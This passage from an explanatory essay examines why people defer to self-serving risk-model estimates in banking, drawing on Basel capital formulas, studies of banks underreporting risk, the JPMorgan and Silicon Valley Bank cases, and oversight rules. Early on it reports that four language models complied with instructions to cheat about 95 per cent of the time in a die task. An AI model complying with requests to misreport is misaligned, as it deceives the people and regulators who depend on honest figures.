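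People asked for a lie more often when they could ask less explicitly. The manager in the home-loan example might well ask her modellers for a model that "uses capital more efficiently" and let them decide how, even if she never told them to enter 0.5 per cent for every borrower.

However, the 15 per cent may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three sets of examples would have produced about 33 per cent honesty. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured honesty by the numbers reported, but careless choices could raise those numbers too.

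In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A bank makes a similar choice when it tests several risk models and adopts the one that gives the lowest estimate of risk.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the die task, and slightly more in a similar task about declaring income for tax. When told to cheat fully, people complied roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. But a conventional risk model cannot refuse at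 all. If a manager wants a lower estimate, a loan officer can object, but a model will produce one as soon as someone changes the right assumption.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. It also cites contrary evidence, including a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

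### How to test the claim directly

None of these experiments gave people both a wrong risk estimate that benefited them and a way to discover the error. Chan measured whether people looked at evidence, but the evidence was not about the size of a risk. In the die experiments, participants knew the truth from the start. The Dutch participants who followed predictions more readily when the predictions matched a stereotype had no financial stake in the answer. It is plausible that people defer most when a risk model's answer serves their financial interest, but this still needs a direct test.

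Researchers could recruit people who work with credit models and give them all the same home-loan files, with a model's estimate of each loan's probability of default. Some estimates would be too low and an equal number too high. Participants could find every error by opening the borrower's records, which would take a few minutes. They could then approve or correct the estimate.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to three kinds of pay. One group would earn more for approving low estimates, like a manager whose bonus rises as required capital falls. Another would earn more for approving high estimates, like an investor who wants to buy the loans cheaply. The third would receive a fixed fee. All three groups would lose the same amount for each error that a later audit found.

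The second group is included to answer the objection from the 1970s. An estimate of 2 per cent may be more surprising than one of 0.5 per cent, and so more worth checking, but it is equally surprising to both groups. If the first group opened the records for 60 per cent of high estimates and 30 per cent of low ones, while the second opened them for 40 per cent of high ones and 50 per cent of low ones, surprise could not explain the reversal, so pay would have to be the reason.

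Some additions would help to separate the four routes:

- The researchers could ask participants to bet on whether an estimate was correct before checking it. Those engaged in motivated reasoning should bet on the welcome answers, while those who had merely calculated that a check didn't pay should be more cautious.
- They could make the records free and instant to open, but record who opened them. People who then looked less often, because they could no longer claim not to have known, would probably be practising wilful ignorance.
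- They could attribute the same estimate to a model, to a colleague or to nobody. If people checked less only when they had a model to point to, they were probably using it as an excuse.

The basic experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between checking rates of 30 and 40 per cent, if each person judged one file. It would need fewer if each person judged several. Researchers could easily recruit that many volunteers online but would struggle to recruit that many bank supervisors.

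Delay would be harder to reproduce in an experiment. The arithmetic above depends heavily on K, the loss the user expects later. An audit at the end of the afternoon is much harder to ignore than a default five years away, so participants might check welcome estimates more often than they do at work. The small sums that researchers can usually afford might have the opposite effect, because few people will spend several minutes checking records to protect a dollar.

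## What happens when a bank's own model sets its capital?

Banks tend to report less risk where a low estimate saves them capital, and those with little capital to spare do it most. Researchers have shown this mainly by comparing what different banks reported about the same borrower. From these data they can tell which banks gain from a low estimate, but not whether the people who approved it had deliberately lowered it, believed it or never checked it. Official inquiries into JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank come closer to establishing what those people did, because the investigators could read internal documents and question staff.

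### What a lower estimate is worth

The Basel formula for loans to companies extends the one for home loans given earlier. The capital K for each euro lent is

K = LGD × [ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ) − PD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

PD is again the probability of default, LGD the share of the loan lost on default, and M the loan's maturity in years. For home loans ρ is fixed, but here it depends on PD:

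ρ = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

The maturity term b also depends on PD:

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind each part of the formula. The formula assumes that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. For a loan with a PD of 1 per cent, an LGD of 45 per cent and a maturity of 2.5 years, Φ⁻¹(0.01) puts that threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Φ⁻¹(0.999), which is 3.09, represents a one-in-a-thousand bad year, and ρ, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes are linked, is about 0.19 for this loan. Together these values give a default rate of about 14 per cent in such a year.

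The formula then subtracts the 1 per cent of ordinary defaults, which provisions should cover. Multiplying the remaining 13 per cent by the LGD gives €5.86 for each €100 lent. The last fraction adds capital for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. For a 2.5-year loan, it multiplies the result by 1.26, so the bank needs about €7.40 of capital.

If the bank reports a PD of 0.5 per cent instead, the default rate in the very bad year falls to 9.8 per cent and the capital falls to about €5.60. On €1 billion of such loans, the lower estimate frees about €18 million of capital.

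The published Basel tables confirm this. They give risk weights. To find the capital it needs for a loan, a bank multiplies the loan by its risk weight and then by 8 per cent. The first two columns of figures below come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The last comes from the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which reflects the 2017 reforms and assumes a 40 per cent loss on default.

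| Reported PD | Risk weight (45% loss) | Capital per €100 (45% loss) | Capital per €100 (40% loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114.86% | €9.19 | €8.17 |
| 1% | 92.32% | €7.39 | €6.56 |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | €5.57 | €4.95 |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €3.96 | €3.52 |
| 0.1% | 29.65% | €2.37 | €2.11 |

Halving the PD from 1 per cent cuts the capital by a quarter here, compared with more than a third for home loans. The Committee assumed that safer companies depend more on the general economy and have more room to be downgraded, so ρ and the maturity adjustment both rise as PD falls. Without those two increases, the capital would have dropped to about €4.70.

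Understating a PD slightly saves the most capital on borrowers who already look safe. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent saves €0.55 per €100 lent, while a cut of the same size near 2 per cent saves only about €0.15. The cut from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent is also very hard to detect, because the bank would expect four defaults a year among 1,000 companies instead of five, and chance alone moves the number by more than that. The Basel Committee now sets a minimum PD of 0.05 per cent for company loans, which affects only the safest borrowers.

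The Committee chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to leave room for errors in banks' estimates, but that room isn't very large. If the true probability of default is 1 per cent and the bank reports 0.5, its losses would exceed its provisions and capital in about one year in 250, ignoring the maturity adjustment.

### One company, two banks

A low estimate may be right, so a useful test needs a comparison. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found one in the way Germany introduced the internal ratings-based approach. Their data cover 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted the approach from 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these 45 banks had some loans under the new approach and others waiting to move to it.

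The banks reported a probability of default (PD) for both kinds of loan. The PD helped determine the capital for the approved loans, while a standard rule set the capital for the waiting loans regardless of the PD. A company that borrowed from two of these banks could have one loan of each kind. Both banks were then estimating the same probability, because a German company that defaults on one loan normally defaults on all of them.

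Behn and colleagues used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, with about 66,000 lending relationships in the first year. For the same company in the same year, banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimate affected their capital requirement. They calculate that these lower estimates reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

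The loans with the lower estimates were not safer. Across all the loans of these 45 banks, the average PD was 1.8 per cent for those under the new rules and 2.6 per cent for those still waiting. Yet the first group defaulted more often in every year. It also paid more interest, 8.8 per cent on average compared with 7.9. If the banks had really thought these borrowers safer, they would probably have charged them less. (The register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, for a much smaller sample.)

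The gap was also widest where a low estimate benefited the bank most. Among loans under the new rules, it was widest for companies with low PDs, where the capital curve is steepest and a given reduction in PD lowers required capital the most. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower PDs, and so did banks whose loans made up more of their balance sheet.

Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. They describe this as a rough calculation, and it is probably an overestimate because the formula calls for default rates in normal conditions and the sample includes a recession.

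### Could the German banks have been honest?

The recession is the most obvious innocent explanation for the underestimates, but it does not seem to fully explain them. Default probabilities based on good years will be too low in a bad one, but the recession hit both lenders to the same company, and the approved models still underestimated defaults during the recovery.

Better private information may well explain a bank's lower estimate in individual cases, but it can't explain the lower estimates on average. If a bank knew something good about a borrower that other lenders didn't, its lower estimate should have been the more accurate one. But defaults exceeded the estimates on loans under the new rules, while on the waiting loans the estimates matched defaults in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards.

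The two groups of models may have differed for reasons unrelated to capital, and that possibility is harder to dismiss. Supervisors approved the better-developed models first. Behn and colleagues confirm that the approved models were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers, and argue that this should have made their PDs more accurate. But a model can rank every borrower correctly and still give all of them estimates that are too low. Banks awaiting approval may also have set their PDs cautiously high to please the supervisor, which would widen the gap. The comparisons among loans already under the new rules are more convincing here, because neither problem explains why banks with less capital report lower PDs for the same company.

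Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about explicit manipulation or fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new rules and the bank reassessed the company, the company's PD did not change significantly. The problem was in new lending. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it, and by 2010 the difference was about 1 point. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

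This could happen without anyone lying. Suppose the model gives two companies a PD of 0.5 per cent, but one has a weakness that the model misses, such as dependence on a single customer, and will pay more interest to get a loan. Both loans need the same capital, so the loan to the weaker company is more profitable. If loan officers keep choosing borrowers like this, the bank accumulates loans whose risk its model underestimates. Managers who accept the model's average PD are then deferring to a figure that the bank's own lending has made too low, even though the high interest rates are evidence against it.

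The supervisors' part is less clear. Underestimation was greater when a bank estimated the loss on default as well as the PD, which gave it more discretion. It was smaller for the few companies with a rating from an outside agency. Supervisors may have checked more closely where they could compare the bank's figure with an outside rating, or banks may have been more careful because they expected such a check. Many of the banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters, so supervisors could have missed the remaining underestimation for lack of time.

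Banks used part of the savings to lend more. Those that adopted the new approach increased lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. As regulators had hoped, the increase was largest for companies with low PDs, but these were also the companies whose defaults the models underestimated most.

### Banks that share a loan

Banks often lend jointly to a large company, and each estimates the risk itself. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The relationship was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, put the difference in probability of default across a bank's portfolio at up to 1 percentage point. A difference that large could raise a typical loan portfolio's capital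 ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9 to 12 per cent.

The result held when Plosser and Santos allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it can't be explained by some banks always having better models or always being more optimistic. They also tested whether the estimates were informative by checking how well they explained the loans' interest rates. Estimates from banks with little capital explained less, the opposite of what one would expect if those banks had special knowledge of the borrowers.

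Temporary optimism remains a possible explanation. Managers who expect a few good years might hold less capital and report lower PDs, and be sincere about both. The supervisor would still have a problem, but the managers would be mistaken about the economy rather than trying to save capital. If they wanted to believe the forecast because it freed capital, that would be motivated reasoning, which these data can't distinguish from ordinary optimism.

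Much of the disagreement between banks seems to have no consistent direction. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks and found that their estimates of the probability of default (PD) for the same loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks set them systematically high or low. It is therefore fairly normal for one bank's PD to be half of another's. A supervisor has more reason for suspicion when a bank's PDs are low for nearly every borrower it shares with other banks, especially if its capital is running down.

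Internal models also have benefits that these studies don't measure. Bruno, Marino and Nocera (2021) report in *Internal Ratings and Bank Opacity* that when large listed European banks made greater use of internal models, outside analysts forecast their earnings more accurately and disagreed less. The likely reason is that banks using the models have to publish more about their loans. The benefit faded at banks with little capital, which fits the other evidence. However, a bank whose earnings are easy to forecast can still hold too little capital for a crisis.

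### Trading losses that exceed the estimate

A bank's estimate of its trading risk can be checked against actual results every day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which banks' losses exceeded their own value-at-risk figures. Banks had more of these days in the quarter after their equity fell. According to the summary in Sizova (2022), *Banks’ Next Top Model*, the study also found that banks with larger trading operations underreported risk more, and that underreporting was concentrated near the point where regulatory penalties begin.

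A bank whose model is merely inaccurate should have excess losses whatever the penalty, so a bank that underreports only when it can avoid a penalty appears to be managing the number. But the same market turmoil can cause both a falling equity ratio and an unexpectedly large trading loss. This is presumably why Begley and colleagues looked at losses in the following quarter and at the penalty threshold, instead of relying on the simple correlation.

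Sizova extended the data to 17 banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2019. Their losses exceeded the estimate on an average of 0.38 days a quarter, compared with about 0.63 for a perfect model, so the models slightly overstated risk overall. But the average was about 0.1 before the crisis, 1.1 between 2007 and 2010, and 0.2 afterwards, so they understated risk during the crisis and overstated it before and after. Models based on recent prices would show much the same cycle even if banks weren't trying to understate risk.

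Banks' changes to their models look more suspicious. Sizova found 252 revisions in public reports, and 146 of them lowered the capital requirement. Where banks disclosed the amounts, the reductions averaged over $125 million and the increases just over $50 million. One more excess loss in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model. If banks revised models mainly to correct them, a poor record should have made a revision more likely. Some of the revisions that lowered the requirement may still have improved the model, particularly where the old one had been far too cautious.

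Sizova also asks what penalties would make a bank tell the truth. In her model, a bank knows the chance ω that its investment will fail and reports some figure to the regulator. A higher reported figure means more required capital K, but a smaller penalty T if the investment does fail. For a bank that cares only about averages, honesty pays if

K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

so the extra capital from reporting slightly more risk must equal the expected saving in penalties. In one of her numerical examples, a bank whose investment has a 40 per cent chance of failing could claim 25 per cent instead. It would need about 14 cents less capital for each dollar invested, but its expected penalty would rise by over 18 cents, so it tells the truth. If the regulator halved the penalties and changed nothing else, lying would pay.

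Actual penalties seem too small to keep banks' reporting honest. Sizova estimates that they directly cost banks an average of at least $11 million in extra capital a quarter, far below the typical saving from a more lenient model. Five of the 17 banks were never penalized. But the average includes many quarters without a penalty, and a single penalty could be much larger. Under the original rules, a bank with a ten-day value-at-risk of $150 million and ten excess losses in a year would have had to hold another $150 million. The newer Basel rules halve the extra charge, and Sizova expects this to make honest reporting less attractive.

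Tighter rules did not obviously help. After the United States introduced new requirements for trading risk in 2013, its banks, compared with the others, had about 1.5 times as many excess losses as before and reported about 35 per cent less risk. Sizova suggests that the added complexity gave them more room to misreport. But the sample includes only six American banks, and other changes at the time could have affected their trading.

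Sizova's data contain some indirect evidence about deference. Banks in countries with more supervisors per bank had fewer excess losses after changing a model. Among banks already paying an extra charge, those whose supervisors had more training also had fewer excess losses. This suggests that some supervisors had let poor models through because they lacked the time or skill to challenge them, but it isn't evidence that they found the models' figures especially persuasive.

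### Loan officers who try again

Even a sound model gives poor results if people choose its inputs to get the answer they want. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined more than 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank, which paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. An officer entered details such as the applicant's income, and the computer returned a score that decided whether the bank could lend. If the score was too low, the officer could change the details and try again.

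Officers made many more attempts when an application had just missed the cut-off than when it had just passed. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so differences in their paperwork are unlikely to explain this. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts moved with it. Loans that had needed more attempts defaulted more often.

An officer may also have innocent reasons to change an application. A rejection may prompt the officer to look again and remember that the applicant has a second job, or notice a typing error. But an officer who corrects only rejected applications leaves in place the errors that helped other applicants pass. This selective checking weakens the score even if every correction is accurate. If all the corrections were accurate, however, one would not expect repeated attempts to predict default.

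The officers were manipulating the score or checking it selectively, and were certainly not deferring to it. Any deference was among their managers, who treated a score from the fifth attempt like one from the first. The managers could have told the two apart, because the bank's computer logged every attempt. The bank's default model would also learn from the altered records, so later estimates could be wrong even when an officer was honest. Repeated scoring resembles ratings shopping, except that every score comes from the same model.

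### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. These contracts pay out according to whether companies default. Two reports from 2013 describe what happened: the bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

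In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit, instead of reducing the office's positions, while staff finished a new model. Staff had been developing it because they thought the old one overstated the risk. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. Its positions kept growing, and their face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

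The modeller had never built a value-at-risk model before. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. One step measured how much a price or rate had changed. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 100 to 102, the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 202, or about 0.99 per cent, instead of 2 ÷ 101, or about 1.98 per cent. The bank's report says it is unclear how much of the fall in value-at-risk this error caused.

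The bank's independent reviewers saw that the process was manual and prone to error, but they approved the model after limited testing against past results and under some pressure to be quick. The bank found the spreadsheet error in May, after heavy losses led it to re-examine the model. It then went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

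The office plainly wanted a lower number, and replacing a model to get one is a kind of manipulation even if the staff believed the old model was wrong. The spreadsheet error looks like an accident, and the managers' acceptance of the result is closer to deference. They and their staff had spent months questioning a model whose results they disliked, then accepted a lower number from a hand-operated spreadsheet. This is about as clear an example of selective checking as the public record offers, though it is only one case. The staff had a serious argument for the change, because the old model may have given them too little credit for positions that offset each other, but that did not justify relying on a new model before anyone had tested it properly.

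The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, had received notice that the bank was over its limit and that a new model would reduce its measured risk. According to the Senate report, the OCC did not question the model. Even without mathematics, an examiner could have asked why measured risk had halved when the positions had not shrunk, or whether the bank would have replaced the model if the new one had given a higher figure. The Senate report also found that the OCC failed to follow up repeated breaches of other risk limits, which no model had hidden. Trusting a reassuring number was therefore only part of the examiners' failure.

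### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Managers used a model to check whether the bank was within its own limits for interest-rate risk, but the model did not set the bank's capital requirement.

The result depended heavily on how long the bank expected customers to keep their deposits there. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $90 of deposits and $10 of equity. If interest rates rise by 2 percentage points and the assets behave like five-year bonds, they lose about $10. A deposit that pays little interest becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the benefit grows with the time it stays. If the bank assumes the deposits will stay for one year, it calculates a gain of about $1.80 on them and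 an overall loss of $8.20. If it assumes three years, the gain is $5.40 and the loss is $4.60. Changing that one assumption nearly halves the measured risk, even though the assets and customers are the same.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve’s Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk at various times since 2017. In April 2022, the bank began to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered its measured risk without removing any risk from its balance sheet. The bank had a consultant's study and its own analysis behind the change, and customers at many banks are slow to move their money. But the Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported because the bank had little history to go on, its deposits had grown very quickly, and rising rates usually make customers leave sooner.

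The timing suggests that managers chose the assumption for its result, since they were breaching a limit and the change brought the figure down. The review does not establish whether this was their motive or they sincerely believed the study. In either case, they had looked inside the model and picked the input that mattered, so automation bias is a poor description of their behaviour.

Federal Reserve staff knew that the bank had interest-rate problems, but issued no formal finding about them after their examinations in 2020 and 2021. In November 2022 they issued one that criticised how the bank modelled this risk. When the bank failed, they were also planning to lower its rating for interest-rate risk. By then they had told the bank that its model was unreliable, so they were not deferring to the model. The review concludes that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was,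 and that they did too little to make it fix the problems they had found. It attributes this partly to a change in supervisory policy after 2018, which led staff to gather more evidence before they acted.

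## What makes people check, and what limits the harm when they do not?

People check an automated system more often when they expect to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. This accountability reduces inattention, but it does less to deter a manager who profits from a low risk estimate, unless she would lose more by being caught than she gains from the estimate. Some capital rules limit the harm from both problems by restricting how far a bank can lower its capital requirement with its own model, even if nobody examines the model. These rules are crude, and the main one is still only partly in force in the European Union.

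### Answering for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used simulated flights with a fallible computer aid. They told some students that they would later have to justify either their overall performance, their accuracy, their speed or their steering. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for speed or steering showed no such improvement. A bank that judges its reviewers by how many files they clear is therefore probably using the wrong kind of accountability.

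The effect of accountability is less certain among professionals. In the study where pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire alarm, making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

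Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. The manager of the home-loan business knows that her superiors would like to need less capital, so if she has to justify the 0.5 per cent to them, she may write a good case for it instead of questioning it.

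Accountability can also appeal to self-interest by increasing the loss a manager expects to face later from a bad approval. In the earlier calculation, raising that loss from €4,000 to more than €5,000 was enough to make the manager check welcome answers too. A bank could do this by auditing a random sample of approvals within the year, while the people who signed them still work there.

### Deciding before seeing the computer's answer

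Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for its answer or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing the answer and an explanation immediately. They worked better for people who enjoy demanding thought. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a bank that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective designs.

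Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and others had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 applications and reviewers used to accept all its answers. If deciding first makes them reject a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, they catch 1 error and reject 9 right answers. Asking reviewers to decide first is worthwhile where they have good information of their own, or where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override.

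Having people record their own estimate before they see the model's does little about self-interest, because a manager who wants a low figure can still write one down. A bank could adapt the idea by making reviewers choose their tests, and the results that would lead them to reject the model, before they learn how it changes the capital requirement. That would make it harder for reviewers to look only for reasons to approve the model, though none of these experiments tried it.

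### Explanations that reinforce existing beliefs

If people accept a model's answers because they can't see how it works, explaining it should help. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) tested this with 607 people in an online investment game. An investor with 10 units of money could keep them or give them to a borrower, who then either paid back 20 or kept everything. The investor saw ten facts about the borrower, such as gender, patience and competitiveness. For 20 of the decisions, everyone also saw an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Roughly half of the participants also saw coloured bars showing how much each fact had counted for or against the borrower.

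Participants who saw the bars explaining the AI's prediction were 5.2 percentage points less inclined, on the study's standardised measure, to invest just because the AI predicted repayment. But they also started to weigh the facts in a way closer to the AI's. Competitiveness, which the bars marked as important, gained the most influence on their decisions. Gender also gained influence, because the AI treated being male as evidence against repayment.

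The investors also changed their beliefs unevenly, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs and discount the rest. The published version of the study (2023) added an experiment in which property professionals estimated the prices of real German apartments, and it again found that misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. If a supervisor already believes that secure jobs make loans safe, a chart of the model's reasoning could strengthen that belief without raising new doubts about the data.

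Bauer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which explanations gave people too much to take in and made them worse at spotting wrong predictions. In a 2025 follow-up with 628 participants, however, Buçinca and others had the AI explain how its choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. People who saw these explanations then made better decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary ones, which shows that they learned more but doesn't show that they would catch more of the AI's errors.

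Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy for inattention. They are a poor remedy for self-interest, because people whose pay depended on results avoided explanations more often in Chan's experiment.

### When human oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a person to check can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people catching the algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably.

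If a rule permits a controversial algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, an agency can adopt one it could not otherwise have defended. The person then catches few of the algorithm's errors but takes the blame for them. In a bank, that person might be a loan officer who confirms 200 automated decisions a day.

Green would move most of the scrutiny to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

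The child-protection workers described earlier noticed when a faulty tool gave wrong scores, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial probably did better than their algorithm would have alone. They had information from family records and telephone calls. Oversight seems to fail mainly when overseers have little information besides the model's answer, which is a reason to give them better information before abandoning human oversight.

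Public approval in advance can also delay updates. The public procedure for changing the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was probably one reason the regulator left its model out of date.

Green would keep human oversight but make agencies show that it works before they rely on it. That requirement seems right for bank models too. It addresses inattention because nobody could count on reviewers' attention without testing it first. It would also help with self-interest, as long as the people who judge the evidence don't profit from what they conclude.

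### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act relies on human oversight. Article 14 requires firms that develop "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law.

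In Skitka's study, teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A warning on a loan officer's screen probably wouldn't reduce omission errors either.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act puts this duty on the developer, although automation bias also depends on people's motives and on how their organisation works. The firm that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but the duty to make them aware of the bias doesn't fall on that firm. A software company can print a warning in its manual, but it can't change the loan officers' bonuses. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties, so the division matters less there. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an authority would have to show that an overseer relied on the output too much, which often means knowing what the right decision was. When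 the output is a single default probability, the right decision may never be known. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards written under the Act should refer to current research on the bias.

Most of this won't apply to the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging individuals' creditworthiness but not calculating capital. Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, adds that systems EU law provides for calculating banks' and insurers' capital requirements should not count as high-risk, though a recital only guides interpretation and isn't binding by itself. The same home-loan model could therefore be high-risk when a bank uses it to decide on an applicant but not when the bank uses it to calculate capital. Banks often do both, because the Basel rules expect them to use their capital estimates in lending decisions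 too.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. As of late 2026, no bank has to comply with Article 14 yet, so there is no experience to judge it by. As written, the article also addresses only inattention.

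### "Effective challenge" in American banks

American regulators saw the problem of self-interest much earlier. In 2011, Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. By this the regulators meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They named three conditions:

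- Incentives: the challengers should be separate from the model's developers, and the bank's pay practices and culture should support them.
- Competence: they need the technical skill to criticise the model and some knowledge of the business that uses it.
- Influence: they need enough authority, and enough support from senior managers, for the bank to act on what they find.

The regulators wanted people with no stake in the result to do most of the validation. They also asked banks to review every model at least once a year and to record each override and how it turned out. If overrides kept improving on the model, the model probably needed rebuilding.

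In official guidance issued a year before JPMorgan's losses, the regulators wrote that a manager whose results depend on a model may ask useful questions about it, but that users are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". This describes selective checking. The regulators cited no data, so the passage shows what experienced supervisors believed but doesn't measure how often users check selectively.

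Of the measures aimed at people, independent review comes closest to dealing with both inattention and incentives. Competent reviewers with enough time can catch what others miss, and reviewers without a bonus at stake are less tempted to accept a low risk estimate. Review failed at JPMorgan in January 2012, nine months after the guidance was issued. The bank's independent reviewers saw the weaknesses of the new value-at-risk model and approved it anyway, so they seem to have lacked influence more than competence.

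### What the agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The table compares the parts of the two documents that matter most here.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, sufficient independence and standing in the organisation |
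| Users who benefit from a result | Warning that they challenge it less | No such warning |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Only with the gap documented and other controls in place | Possible, for example for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
| Models from vendors | Validation applies equally | Principles still apply, though banks may not receive the code or data |
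| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also wrote that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new text is weaker on self-interest because the agencies dropped the passage about users, who often have the most to gain from a low estimate. It does mention conflicts of interest, and gives the example of developers and validators whose incentives differ. The agencies still expect business managers to question a model, particularly when its results are unexpected, but a manager who hoped for a low estimate may not be surprised by one.

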